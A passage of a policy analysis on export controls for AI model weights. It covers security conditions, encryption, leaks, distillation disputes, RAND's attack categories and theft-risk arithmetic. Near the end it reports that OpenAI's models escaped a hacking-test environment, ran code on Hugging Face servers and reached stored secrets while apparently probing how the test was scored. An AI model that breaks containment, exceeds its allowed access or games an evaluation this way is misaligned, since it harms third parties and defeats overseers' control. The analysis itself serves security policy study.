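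The main reward for these operators was chips. In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) describes computing power as the framework's "strategic leverage point." According to the White House, an approved operator from outside the allied countries could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, while all the unapproved buyers in a country had to share about 50,000. CSIS prices 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $1.25 billion, so 320,000 would cost about $8 billion. A company planning to spend that much has a strong reason to accept audits.

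Universal status let allied companies build data centres across most of the world, but they had to accept the annex's rules on weights to get their chips. So the government could demand protection for weights even from a company that cared mostly about hardware. Tying chips to weight security did less to protect weights held by local operators. These operators could get more chips by improving their security, but the annex did not let them keep controlled weights in their own data centres outside the allied countries.

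### What the data centre had to do

A company that only wanted to export weights under the exception had to meet three of the annex's 19 paragraphs (14, 15 and 18). The rest applied to validated end users, and several did not concern weights.

| Paragraphs | Main demands | What they protect | Needed to export weights under the exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6, 10, 16, 17 | Limits on moving chips, caps by country, reports of installations, secure shipping and disposal | Chips | No |
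| 8 | Weights only in permitted countries and facilities | Weights | No, because the exception set its own limits on place |
| 13 | No Chinese or other adversary control or influence over the company | Both | No |
| 14 | Secure buildings and networks, checked every year by an outside assessor | Both | Yes |
| 15 | Usage logs, separate storage and limits on how fast data can leave | Mainly weights | Yes |
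| 18 | Staff vetting and a programme against insider threats | Both | Yes |

Paragraph 14 took its general standard from FedRAMP High, the strictest level that the US government sets for cloud services holding its unclassified data, and added nine controls from the same federal catalogue. An accredited assessor had to attest each year that the data centre complied. To guard against theft by people who can reach the machines, operators also had to install mechanisms to detect tampering, keep windows out of the server areas, and either patrol the site around the clock or fit an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

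Operators also had to give the highest federal confidentiality rating to both weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". The security conditions therefore covered training methods held in a data centre that had to comply, even though, as the sceptics point out, a spy could steal such methods without taking anything that 4E091 controlled. A licence condition can cover anything the government wants to protect, including things that need no licence.

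Paragraph 15 dealt most directly with the theft of weights. It required the holder to store them on devices that no other organisation used. The holder also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights and limit its data rate to what its proper purpose required. If someone could still extract the whole model within six months at that rate, the interface had to be narrow and have a defined job, such as answering customers' questions.

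Six months is a strict test, because a 4-terabyte file would take that long to leave at only about 2 megabits per second. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, it would be gone in under four days. Almost any ordinary network link therefore fails the test, and an engineer could not have both a general-purpose login to the machines that hold the weights and a fast connection out of the building. A hacker who took over the engineer's account would face the same limits, and would have to get past them or spend months sending out data at the risk of being noticed. The test is weaker against a thief who can compress the model inside the data centre. Storing each number in a quarter of the space makes the model slightly worse but cuts the extraction time to a quarter.

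Under paragraph 18, the operator had to vet everyone who could enter the server building without an escort. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies from those countries. It also needed a programme to spot insiders who might misuse their access. These requirements applied to Americans and foreigners alike. The ordinary deemed-export rule depends only on nationality, and BIS had waived it for the permanent staff of American and allied companies. So the rule guarded against insiders mainly through vetting, and hardly at all through licences for individual employees.

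CSIS calls the cybersecurity controls for weights the strictest of the 19 sets of requirements, but it also notes that the large cloud companies of allied countries already ran compliance systems that made many of the requirements routine. Firms elsewhere would have had much more work to do, though they could not hold controlled weights under the exception. The rule would therefore have raised general security least at the companies that were allowed to have the weights. Most of the gain at those companies would have come from the AI-specific requirements, such as the dedicated devices and the limits on output.

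The text also left ways around the conditions. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports that BIS would have reviewed applications to send closed weights to allied countries under a presumption of approval. A company whose data centre in Germany did not meet paragraph 15 could therefore have applied for an individual licence and expected to get it. BIS might have included the same security requirements in that licence, but the review policy did not oblige it to.

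A developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its model. CSIS worries about this because countries outside the allied group would have had a reason to build on open models to avoid American export law. A company that makes its money selling access to a closed model would lose far more by publishing it than it would save on security. But a state-backed laboratory with few customers might find publication attractive, and anyone could then get the weights without stealing them.

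The most serious gap is that the exception set security requirements only for the facility that received the weights, so a thief who found that facility too difficult could try to steal a copy in the United States. A stronger control would allow a developer to export a copy only if every copy was protected, including those in its own country. The annex may have partly done this, because it required security at "the VEU's datacenters" without limiting that to foreign ones. If BIS had read the phrase broadly, an American company that wanted universal status would have had to secure its American sites too. That would have answered much of the objection that export controls miss most of the copies, but BIS never had to decide how to read the phrase.

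### Encrypted copies

Another part of American export law rewards good protection without requiring approval or an audit. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if it is properly encrypted. The encryption must be end to end, which means the file stays unreadable from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party, such as the cloud company storing it, gets the means to open it. The method must meet a US federal standard or work at least as well. The company must not deliberately store the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

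4E091 classed weights as technology, so this provision applied to them. Suppose a developer wants to keep a backup in Frankfurt. If it sends the unencrypted file, it has exported the weights and needs a licence or an exception. If it encrypts the file and keeps the key in the United States, the transfer does not count as an export, and a thief who takes the disks cannot read the weights without the key. Sending the key to someone in Frankfurt, knowing that this will release the weights there, requires the same authorisation as exporting the weights, so the law in effect controls the key that a thief would need.

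This is the clearest example of an export control that makes theft harder, because the easiest way to comply is also a good defence. But it protects only copies in storage or in transit. A site that hosts the model has to be able to decrypt the weights to run it. The copies that serve foreign customers therefore needed permission anyway, and an attacker inside the site could look for the decrypted weights while the model is running.

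The reward for encrypting weights also depends on the government enforcing a licence requirement. No developer ever had to get a licence under 4E091, so encryption never spared anyone from applying for one.

### Buyers, partners and subsidiaries

A start-up that is running out of money, or an investor in one, might willingly hand valuable weights to a rival. The sceptics assume that nobody would, which is fair for a rich laboratory whose business depends on a closed model. A rival might also get weights through a joint venture, or by setting up a subsidiary in a friendly country and becoming a customer there.

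Gibson Dunn quotes BIS's finding that Chinese companies used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. BIS thought the risk was greater for weights, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere in the world instantly. According to CSIS, the main worry was that a subsidiary would train a large model abroad and then transfer the weights to China.

For this reason the rule looked at who owned the recipient as well as where it was. A Chinese company's London subsidiary counted as Chinese, so it could not receive controlled weights under the exception that covered British companies. BIS also gave cloud companies a new warning sign, which was a customer from outside the listed countries wanting help to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or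 tell the customer that one was needed. A cloud company that ignored the sign risked a charge of aiding an illegal export.

Validated end users faced closer checks. They could have no ties to military or intelligence customers on BIS's lists, and they had to disclose joint ventures with Chinese companies and report all but very small Chinese shareholdings. They also had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, a requirement that is relevant to Arnold's worry about foreign parts in American data centres.

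These rules mainly reduce L, the chance of a lawful transfer, but they may also reduce T. A business partner gets passwords, visits and meetings with engineers, and its staff can use them to steal whatever the contract does not give them. The same is true of a shareholder with a board seat. If a control keeps a rival out of these positions, it removes some opportunities for insiders to steal the weights.

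The purchase argument is fairly strong for acquisitions and open partnerships, because the rules work best against deals that leave a trail, but it is weak for secret transfers within a corporate group. The sale of a company involves contracts, lawyers and bank transfers, so it is hard to hide from a regulator, and most respectable firms won't try. A foreign subsidiary that quietly sends its parent a file is much harder to catch. Gibson Dunn says BIS has arguably extended its authority over foreign-made products much faster than its ability to enforce it, and wonders how foreign developers would even learn that the rule on weights applied to them.

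### An extra crime for the insider

An employee who passes weights to a foreign government already commits a crime, usually theft of trade secrets and perhaps economic espionage. An export control makes the transfer a second crime, which prosecutors may find easier to prove. To prove trade-secret theft, they must show that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner. An export case requires them to show that the defendant sent a controlled item abroad without a licence and knew that this was unlawful.

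The owner's consent is no defence to the export charge. If the chief executive of a laboratory sells the weights in a private deal, no trade secret has been stolen, but the sale can still be an illegal export. Each export violation also carries a maximum of 20 years in prison under federal law, compared with 10 years for ordinary theft of trade secrets and 15 for economic espionage.

The extra years in prison probably deter few people. An engineer who plans to leave the country before anyone notices, or who works for an intelligence service that will protect him, is not weighing the maximum sentence. The export charge probably matters more for people in the grey area, such as a founder who tells himself he is only sharing his own work with an overseas partner. A clear rule against exporting the weights without a licence removes that excuse. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to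 restrict access and keep records, because the company can be liable for an illegal export.

### Conditions that nobody had to meet

BIS set 15 January 2026 as the date for complying with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, so no data centre ever had to keep its weights on dedicated devices or limit its output because of 4E091. Even on the original timetable, companies would have spent eight months under the licence requirement before the main security conditions applied.

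BIS created the programme for approving data centres in October 2024, slightly before the control on weights, to cover exports of chips and other listed items. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes the programme's planned on-site reviews and commitments to "extensive physical and logical security". Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) noted at the programme's launch that BIS had not yet named any approved data centre. After the AI Diffusion Rule, the government added *New BIS License Types* to the export filing system for the two kinds of approved operator, so exporters had codes to enter on their forms. The annex was still in the regulations in August 2026, more than a year after officials stopped enforcing the rule.

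Supporters can fairly reply that the conditions did not fail, because the government withdrew them before they were tested. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it did not claim that data centres had met the requirements and still had their weights stolen. But supporters can't point to a success either, so they have to rely on evidence from other fields in which governments have made security a condition of holding something valuable.

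Supporters of the controls might also argue that security conditions change companies' behaviour before they become binding. BIS made some exceptions and approvals available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them. In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn told its clients to start preparing, because it expected enough of the framework to survive the change of president. Some companies may have started security work earlier as a result, but a law firm's advice is poor evidence that they did, and four months later they no longer had a legal reason to continue.

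The rule's details never went through the usual revision either. The docket (BIS 2025) held 67 public comments when the comment period closed in mid-May, the same week Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Developers and cloud companies know best whether the six-month test is workable and whether FedRAMP High suits AI data centers, and a final rule could have taken their answers into account.

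BIS allowed a year for compliance because companies cannot rebuild their data centres, hire assessors and vet their staff in a few weeks, so a government that waits until a dangerous model exists will have only blunt tools, such as a ban. If the rule had stayed in force, the security paragraphs would have applied for five months when Commerce sent its first letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They would not have fixed the bypass that worried officials, but any foreign data centre that received the weights under the exception would already have had to meet them.

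## What the record shows about how weights and AI secrets leak

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a laboratory and copied a frontier model's weights, though people on both sides of the argument tend to picture theft this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights by anyone up to December 2025, and none of the widely reported breaches of 2026 appears to be a state theft of frontier weights. In the two known cases where a leading model's weights leaked, the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

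| Case | What got out | Who took it | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and data centres | An engineer, Linwei Ding | Criminal trial |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Full weights | Someone with a copy meant for researchers | The weights appeared online |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of how its technology works | A hacker, apparently acting alone | Press report in 2024 |
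| Mistral, January 2024 | Full weights of an older model, compressed | An employee of an early customer | The weights appeared online |
| Anthropic's Claude, disclosed in 2026 | Answers to millions of questions | Chinese AI developers, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's records of its own accounts |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customer data, datasets and some unfinished models | Criminals | Company notices and press reports |

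### Copies given to researchers and customers

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had put the files online for anyone to download. A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer posted a compressed copy. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was genuine. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking permanently, and cites press reports of these two leaks.

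In both cases the developer willingly shared the weights, and the recipient, or someone close to the recipient, passed them on. A licensing rule can affect that initial sharing if the recipient is abroad, but it does nothing about a careless recipient in the developer's own country.

The two leaks are a poor guide to what would happen to a closed frontier model today. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they took up about 130 gigabytes, a thirtieth of the size of the 4-terabyte model in the earlier example. Meta trained it with well under a hundredth of 4E091's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the American control would not have covered it. Meta and Mistral also regularly gave models away, whereas a company that earns billions from a closed model has far more reason to be careful about who gets a copy.

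But closed developers sometimes let other organisations run their models. The developer then depends on the other organisation's staff and security as well as its own. RAND lists this as one of five settings in which weights need protection, along with training, research, the developer's own use and the service offered to the public.

### Break-ins

The best-known break-in at a frontier laboratory happened at OpenAI in early 2023. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which relays a New York Times report, a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology and stole details of its design. The hacker is not thought to have reached training data, algorithms or customer information. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach that April but did not tell the public, because no customer data was missing and the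 hacker seemed to be a private individual with no government ties. OpenAI had not confirmed the details when ITPro wrote.

The incident is weak evidence of espionage, since the only known suspect was not a spy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, inferred that a state could have broken in the same way. The case also shows that a lab can keep a break-in out of the news for more than a year.

Messaging systems seem to have remained a weak point. In October 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. He considered it the scariest of a run of recent hacks, most of which he attributed to testers and well-meaning hackers. This is one commentator's account, and access to staff chat is far short of access to the servers that hold the weights. But engineers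 discuss unpublished methods in staff chat and sometimes share passwords there.

Criminals came closer to weights at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known gang seeking money. On 24 October an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the first intruders had accessed some partly built AI models.

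If those files included weights, hackers stole weights in 2026, but nothing in the reports suggests that the weights came from a frontier model. Many businesses use a host like Fireworks to adapt open models to their own needs. An adapted model may be valuable to its owner but of little interest to a foreign government.

Most criminals who want to use a leading model can steal access to it more easily than they can steal its weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which draws on research by Google and its security firm Mandiant, describes gangs that steal companies' passwords and access keys and run AI models at the victims' expense. One underground service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models that would cost $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller. A thief who supplied the service with stolen keys made more than 500,000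 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. A gang that stole the weights instead would have to find and run dozens of specialised chips, and would be left with an ageing model.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a single machine for training and running large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer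 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to the ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the copying.

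Ding's seven trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, still above the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. The sanctions cover five entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The government needs much less proof to impose sanctions than to win a conviction, so the sanctions don't settle whether Ding was working for China or for himself.

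Ding's case is weak support for export controls. He took no weights, so 4E091 would not have covered what he stole, although other controls on chip technology might have. A deemed-export rule would not have required Google to get permission before showing him the files, because he had become a lawful permanent resident in 2021 and no longer counted as a foreign person. Closer supervision had a better chance of catching him. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

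The case somewhat supports the idea that an export charge helps prosecutors. The espionage counts failed on the question of whom Ding meant to benefit, which an export charge does not raise. But copying files to a personal account with an American company might not have counted as an export.

Know-how is also much easier to take than weights, as Ding's case shows. As plain text, the two thousand pages he took come to about 6 megabytes. A 4-terabyte weight file is more than 600,000 times larger, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of the weights for months would let his documents through in less than a minute. RAND considered weights more practical to protect and left the security of architecture, source code and training data out of its study.

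A rival with the necessary chips and engineers can use stolen know-how to build its next model as well as to copy the current one. The sceptics are therefore right that a laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its advantage. Export controls on weights, and security measures designed around the weights' large file size, do little to prevent the theft of know-how.

### Copying a model by questioning it

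Distillation accounts for by far the largest numbers in the public record. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article from the Russian-language news site The Insider, cites Anthropic's figures of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts.

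Those figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, as many as a busy ordinary customer might produce. This helps explain why developers struggle to block distillation without turning away paying users. If the average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, the three companies would have collected about 16 billion tokens. Developers now train large models on 10 trillion or more, so the answers could not have replaced ordinary training. They could still have helped a lot in its last stages, when a developer teaches an already capable model to write code or work through problems.

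The dispute became political after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make the model. He said the company had built an internal system that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand. If he is right, the company also got around the chip controls, which are supposed to make stolen weights harder to use.

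Kratsios cited information held by the government, so outsiders have had to look for signs in K3 itself. A screenshot circulated of K3 calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed a larger set of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is consistent with distillation, but text written by Claude is now common on the internet, and a model could pick up the name from ordinary web pages. The answers also don't show which version of Claude the text came from.

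Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. The dates also make it unlikely that Fable explains most of K3's ability. Anthropic had switched Fable off on 12 June, soon after its release, and restored it on 1 July, fifteen days before K3 came out. Moonshot could have collected useful material in that time, but it must already have done most of the work of training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

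Anthropic published more detailed accusations in September. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly passed requests from users of its own chatbot to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and used the answers for training. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in one instance, most of them to its Opus model. It linked the activity to 5,380 fake accounts, mostly registered to Singapore and Japan, and accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar practices. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that American accusations of industrial distillation had no factual or legal basis.

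Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the dispute, but only Anthropic and the companies can see the accounts. Its records can show that a group of accounts behaved suspiciously, and perhaps who controlled them, but the training happened on Moonshot's computers, which Anthropic can't see. So the claim that Chinese developers used Claude heavily under false names is better supported than the claim that their models got much of their ability from it.

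Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. If the Commerce Department had turned its June letters into a general rule requiring a licence for every foreign user, Anthropic would have had to enforce it with much the same identity checks that these accounts had got past. The rule would have added legal penalties, but Moonshot is in China, where American prosecutors can't easily reach it.

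Distillation may also become cheaper. Developers usually hide most of the reasoning that a model produces before it answers, partly because it would be good training data for competitors. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move this reasoning from one model to another. They warned that the flaw could cut the cost of distilling a rival model, though their work was a demonstration and not a known case of copying.

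### RAND's list of 38 methods

Public cases show what thieves have been caught doing. To find out what a determined state might do, RAND's researchers collected possible attack methods from published work and expert interviews, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one in a real attack on some computer system. They kept a method without such evidence if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in secret.

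The final list has 38 methods in nine categories. Twelve involve running unauthorised code, stealing passwords or defeating access controls. Three bypass the main defences, for instance by finding a less protected copy. Seven require physical access, which could include an armed break-in, and five work through people, by bribery, extortion or getting someone hired. Three target supply chains and three rely on interception. The last five are specific to AI and include distillation, because RAND's study covers imitating a model as well as copying its file.

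RAND then asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for anyone weaker than a leading state organisation. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states. They also agreed that insiders were a serious danger and that nobody knew how well the AI-specific methods would work.

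For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic protection, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never got them. The scores show where a weakly defended company should expect trouble. They don't measure the chance of stealing a frontier model, so they can't be used for T, the chance of theft in the earlier calculation.

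RAND nevertheless concludes that, if AI advances quickly, adequate security against the strongest attackers will take investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be." To stop even the routine operations of leading state hackers, developers following its SL4 list must isolate the stored weights, use hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and have people review sensitive actions before they take effect.

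A company may also underestimate how cheap an attack is for a state. Security specialists often rate a defence by the price of breaking it, such as $500,000 to find or buy a flaw in a web browser. An intelligence service that already has the flaw pays much less to use it again. However, RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount their biggest operations, so a laboratory has to be very important to attract one.

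### What developers say they can withstand

Under the safety policy it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights from criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders. It expressly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and it means Anthropic did not claim to prevent targeted theft by a state, which is what worries the sceptics most. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its security may have improved.

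The company still warned investors about theft when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions attacks by states and insiders, people who might take jobs under false identities, and employees who might be pressured to share secrets. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects to lose its weights. But the warning matches RAND's findings on insiders, and it would be odd for a company to give it if it believed it could keep every intelligence service out.

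No developer is known to have shown publicly, with outside testing, that it can stop a top-priority state operation. This would be hard to prove, because the skilled testers a company can hire don't have an intelligence service's stock of undisclosed security flaws and can't legally bribe or threaten the staff.

### Whether AI makes theft cheaper

An accident in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that AI systems can break into AI companies. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production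 servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, which in computer security usually means passwords and access keys.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents are not reported to have copied OpenAI's weights, and most of the models on Hugging Face are free to download anyway. But the incident shows that software can now do work in a real break-in that used to require a skilled team. This is consistent with the results of the British and American tests of simulated break-ins described earlier.

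Cheaper attacks matter because a thief can make more of them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give 92 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because one good defence can stop all fifty and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which is why Moussouris and other security specialists objected to losing Fable.

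Nobody has published figures for the cost of stealing a closed model's weights with or without AI, so the size of AI's effect is unknown. AI probably helps weaker attackers most, since major intelligence services already have expert hackers. That would narrow the gap between criminal gangs and states, and protection that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be adequate.

### Why the public record misleads

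The public cases are a biased sample. The LLaMA leak became public because someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. If that person had quietly sold them to one buyer, Meta might never have known. Distillation leaves traces in the developer's own records, and the developer has commercial and political reasons to publish them. A spy who copies weights tries to leave no trace, and the government that receives them has strong reasons to keep its use of them secret.

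A victim that notices a breach may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. It may also take weeks to establish what it has lost. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, first heard about a breach on 2 November and learned four days later that intruders might have seen its customers' data. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security specialists it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

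A short calculation shows how little the lack of confirmed cases should reassure anyone. Let P be the chance, before looking at the record, that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and let v be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After hearing of no theft, the chance that there has been one is

P(1 − v) / (1 − Pv).

If P is 30 per cent and v is 10 per cent, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to about 28 per cent. If v were 90 per cent, it would fall to 4 per cent. RAND's interviews suggest that v is low. It may be somewhat higher for weights than for ordinary secrets, because the file is hard to move unnoticed and people might recognize a stolen model from its answers if it were offered to the public. But a state could avoid the second risk by keeping the model private.

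The same reasoning limits what the sceptics can claim. Nobody has seen a theft, but that could be because thefts are kept secret or because none has taken place. The sceptics' case that China could steal a leading laboratory's weights rests on expert judgement, states' record against other well-defended targets, and the limits Anthropic has admitted. That is enough to plan on a high T when a top intelligence service makes the theft a priority. It doesn't show that espionage is the main way rivals have caught up so far, and the evidence for distillation, though disputed, is stronger.

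The record also offers some support for export controls. Both confirmed leaks of a leading model's weights came from copies that the developer had chosen to share, and that is the decision a licence can govern most directly.

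## Whether fewer storage sites lower the risk of theft

The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model had copies of the weights. A developer that opens a data centre abroad gives away less, because it can keep control of the software and sell only the use of the model. But a working copy of the weights is in a building that other people can enter. The benefit of limiting foreign data centres depends on what those people can do there and on how secure the copies at home are.

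### What a new site adds

RAND treats the number of copies as a basic security concern. Even at SL2, its second-lowest security level, it tells organisations to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this.

Every hosting site needs technicians to replace failed parts, engineers to run the network, and guards. Most of them never need access to the weights, but they work near the machines. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a developer should authorise to access the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. A developer with sites on three continents will struggle to keep the number that low.

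Each site also adds local suppliers of power, cooling, construction and network connections. At SL3, RAND recommends that the developer check the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

Physical custody matters more as the attacker gets stronger. At SL3, someone has to guard or lock the data centre at all times and sweep it for intruders and unauthorised devices. SL4 adds a log of everyone who enters and a ban on bringing devices near the machines. At SL5, nobody may enter unsupervised. A developer that rents space has to trust the data centre's owner to do much of this.

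The host government poses a different risk because it doesn't need to break in. It can order a local company to let officials in, hand over a disk or allow officials to connect their own equipment. Guards don't protect against this if they are unwilling to stop officials. The government may also be able to forbid the company to tell anyone, and the developer can fight the order in the local courts only if it hears about it.

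All of this is also true of data centres in the United States, where the government can compel companies too. But American export controls are meant to keep the weights from a rival, and a foreign host may be friendly to that rival or want the weights for itself.

### How the risks add up

Treat the developer's home country as a single site, and let h be the chance that a thief gets the weights there within a year. Let a be the chance at each of n foreign sites. If the breaches are independent, the thief fails everywhere with probability (1 − h)(1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance that the weights leak somewhere is

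1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)ⁿ.

Suppose a control cuts the number of foreign sites from six to two, and its security conditions lower the yearly risk of theft at each from 5 to 3 per cent. The table shows the total risk when the weights are well guarded at home (h = 0.10) and when they are badly guarded there (h = 0.60). It also shows each change on its own. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Foreign sites | Yearly risk at each | Total if h = 0.10 | Total if h = 0.60 |
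|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

With a well-guarded home, the control cuts the risk by more than half, from 0.34 to 0.15. With a badly guarded one, it only gets from 0.71 to 0.62. The gain is always

(1 − h) × [(1 − 0.03)² − (1 − 0.05)⁶], or about 0.21 × (1 − h).

Protecting the foreign copies helps only in years when the thief would have failed at home. If h is 0.60, the thief gets the file at home in six years out of ten, and protection abroad makes no difference in those years. The sceptics' point that one copy is enough therefore applies to storage sites as well as to routes.

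On these numbers, closing sites lowers the risk more than guarding them better does, but that depends on which sites close. Suppose that five of the six foreign sites each have a yearly risk of 0.02 and the sixth has a risk of 0.20. With h at 0.10, the total risk is 0.35. Closing the riskiest site lowers it to 0.19, while closing four of the others lowers it only to 0.29. A government that examines each site can therefore reduce the risk more than one that caps the number of sites.

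The AI Diffusion Rule limited where companies could put their chips. According to CSIS, an American company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the listed allied countries combined, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. One copy of a 4-terabyte model needs about thirty H200s, far less than 7 per cent of a large cloud company's stock, so the company could have stayed within its caps and still put copies in dozens of countries. For American and allied companies, the rule mainly affected *a*, through its security conditions. It reduced *n* by keeping the weights away from companies based anywhere else.

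The example also assumes that the copies from the four closed sites disappear. Their customers still want the model, and the developer may open new data centres at home to serve them. If it replaces the four foreign sites with four new American ones that each carry the same 3 per cent risk, the total goes back up to 0.25, which is what better security alone would have achieved. The developer can avoid this by adding chips to buildings that already hold the weights.

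A thief with fewer sites to attack may also put more effort into each. If h, the chance of theft at home, starts at 0.10, it would have to rise to about 0.30 to cancel the whole benefit of the control. If it starts at 0.60, a rise to 0.69 would be enough.

### When one flaw opens every site

Developers have good reasons to run the same software everywhere, so a flaw that lets a hacker into one site may let the hacker into all of them. Flaws like this are common. RAND cites WannaCry, a malicious program that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a single weakness in Windows. It also counts 21 serious flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects a large share of internet connections. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most flaws reported from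 China before anyone has fixed them.

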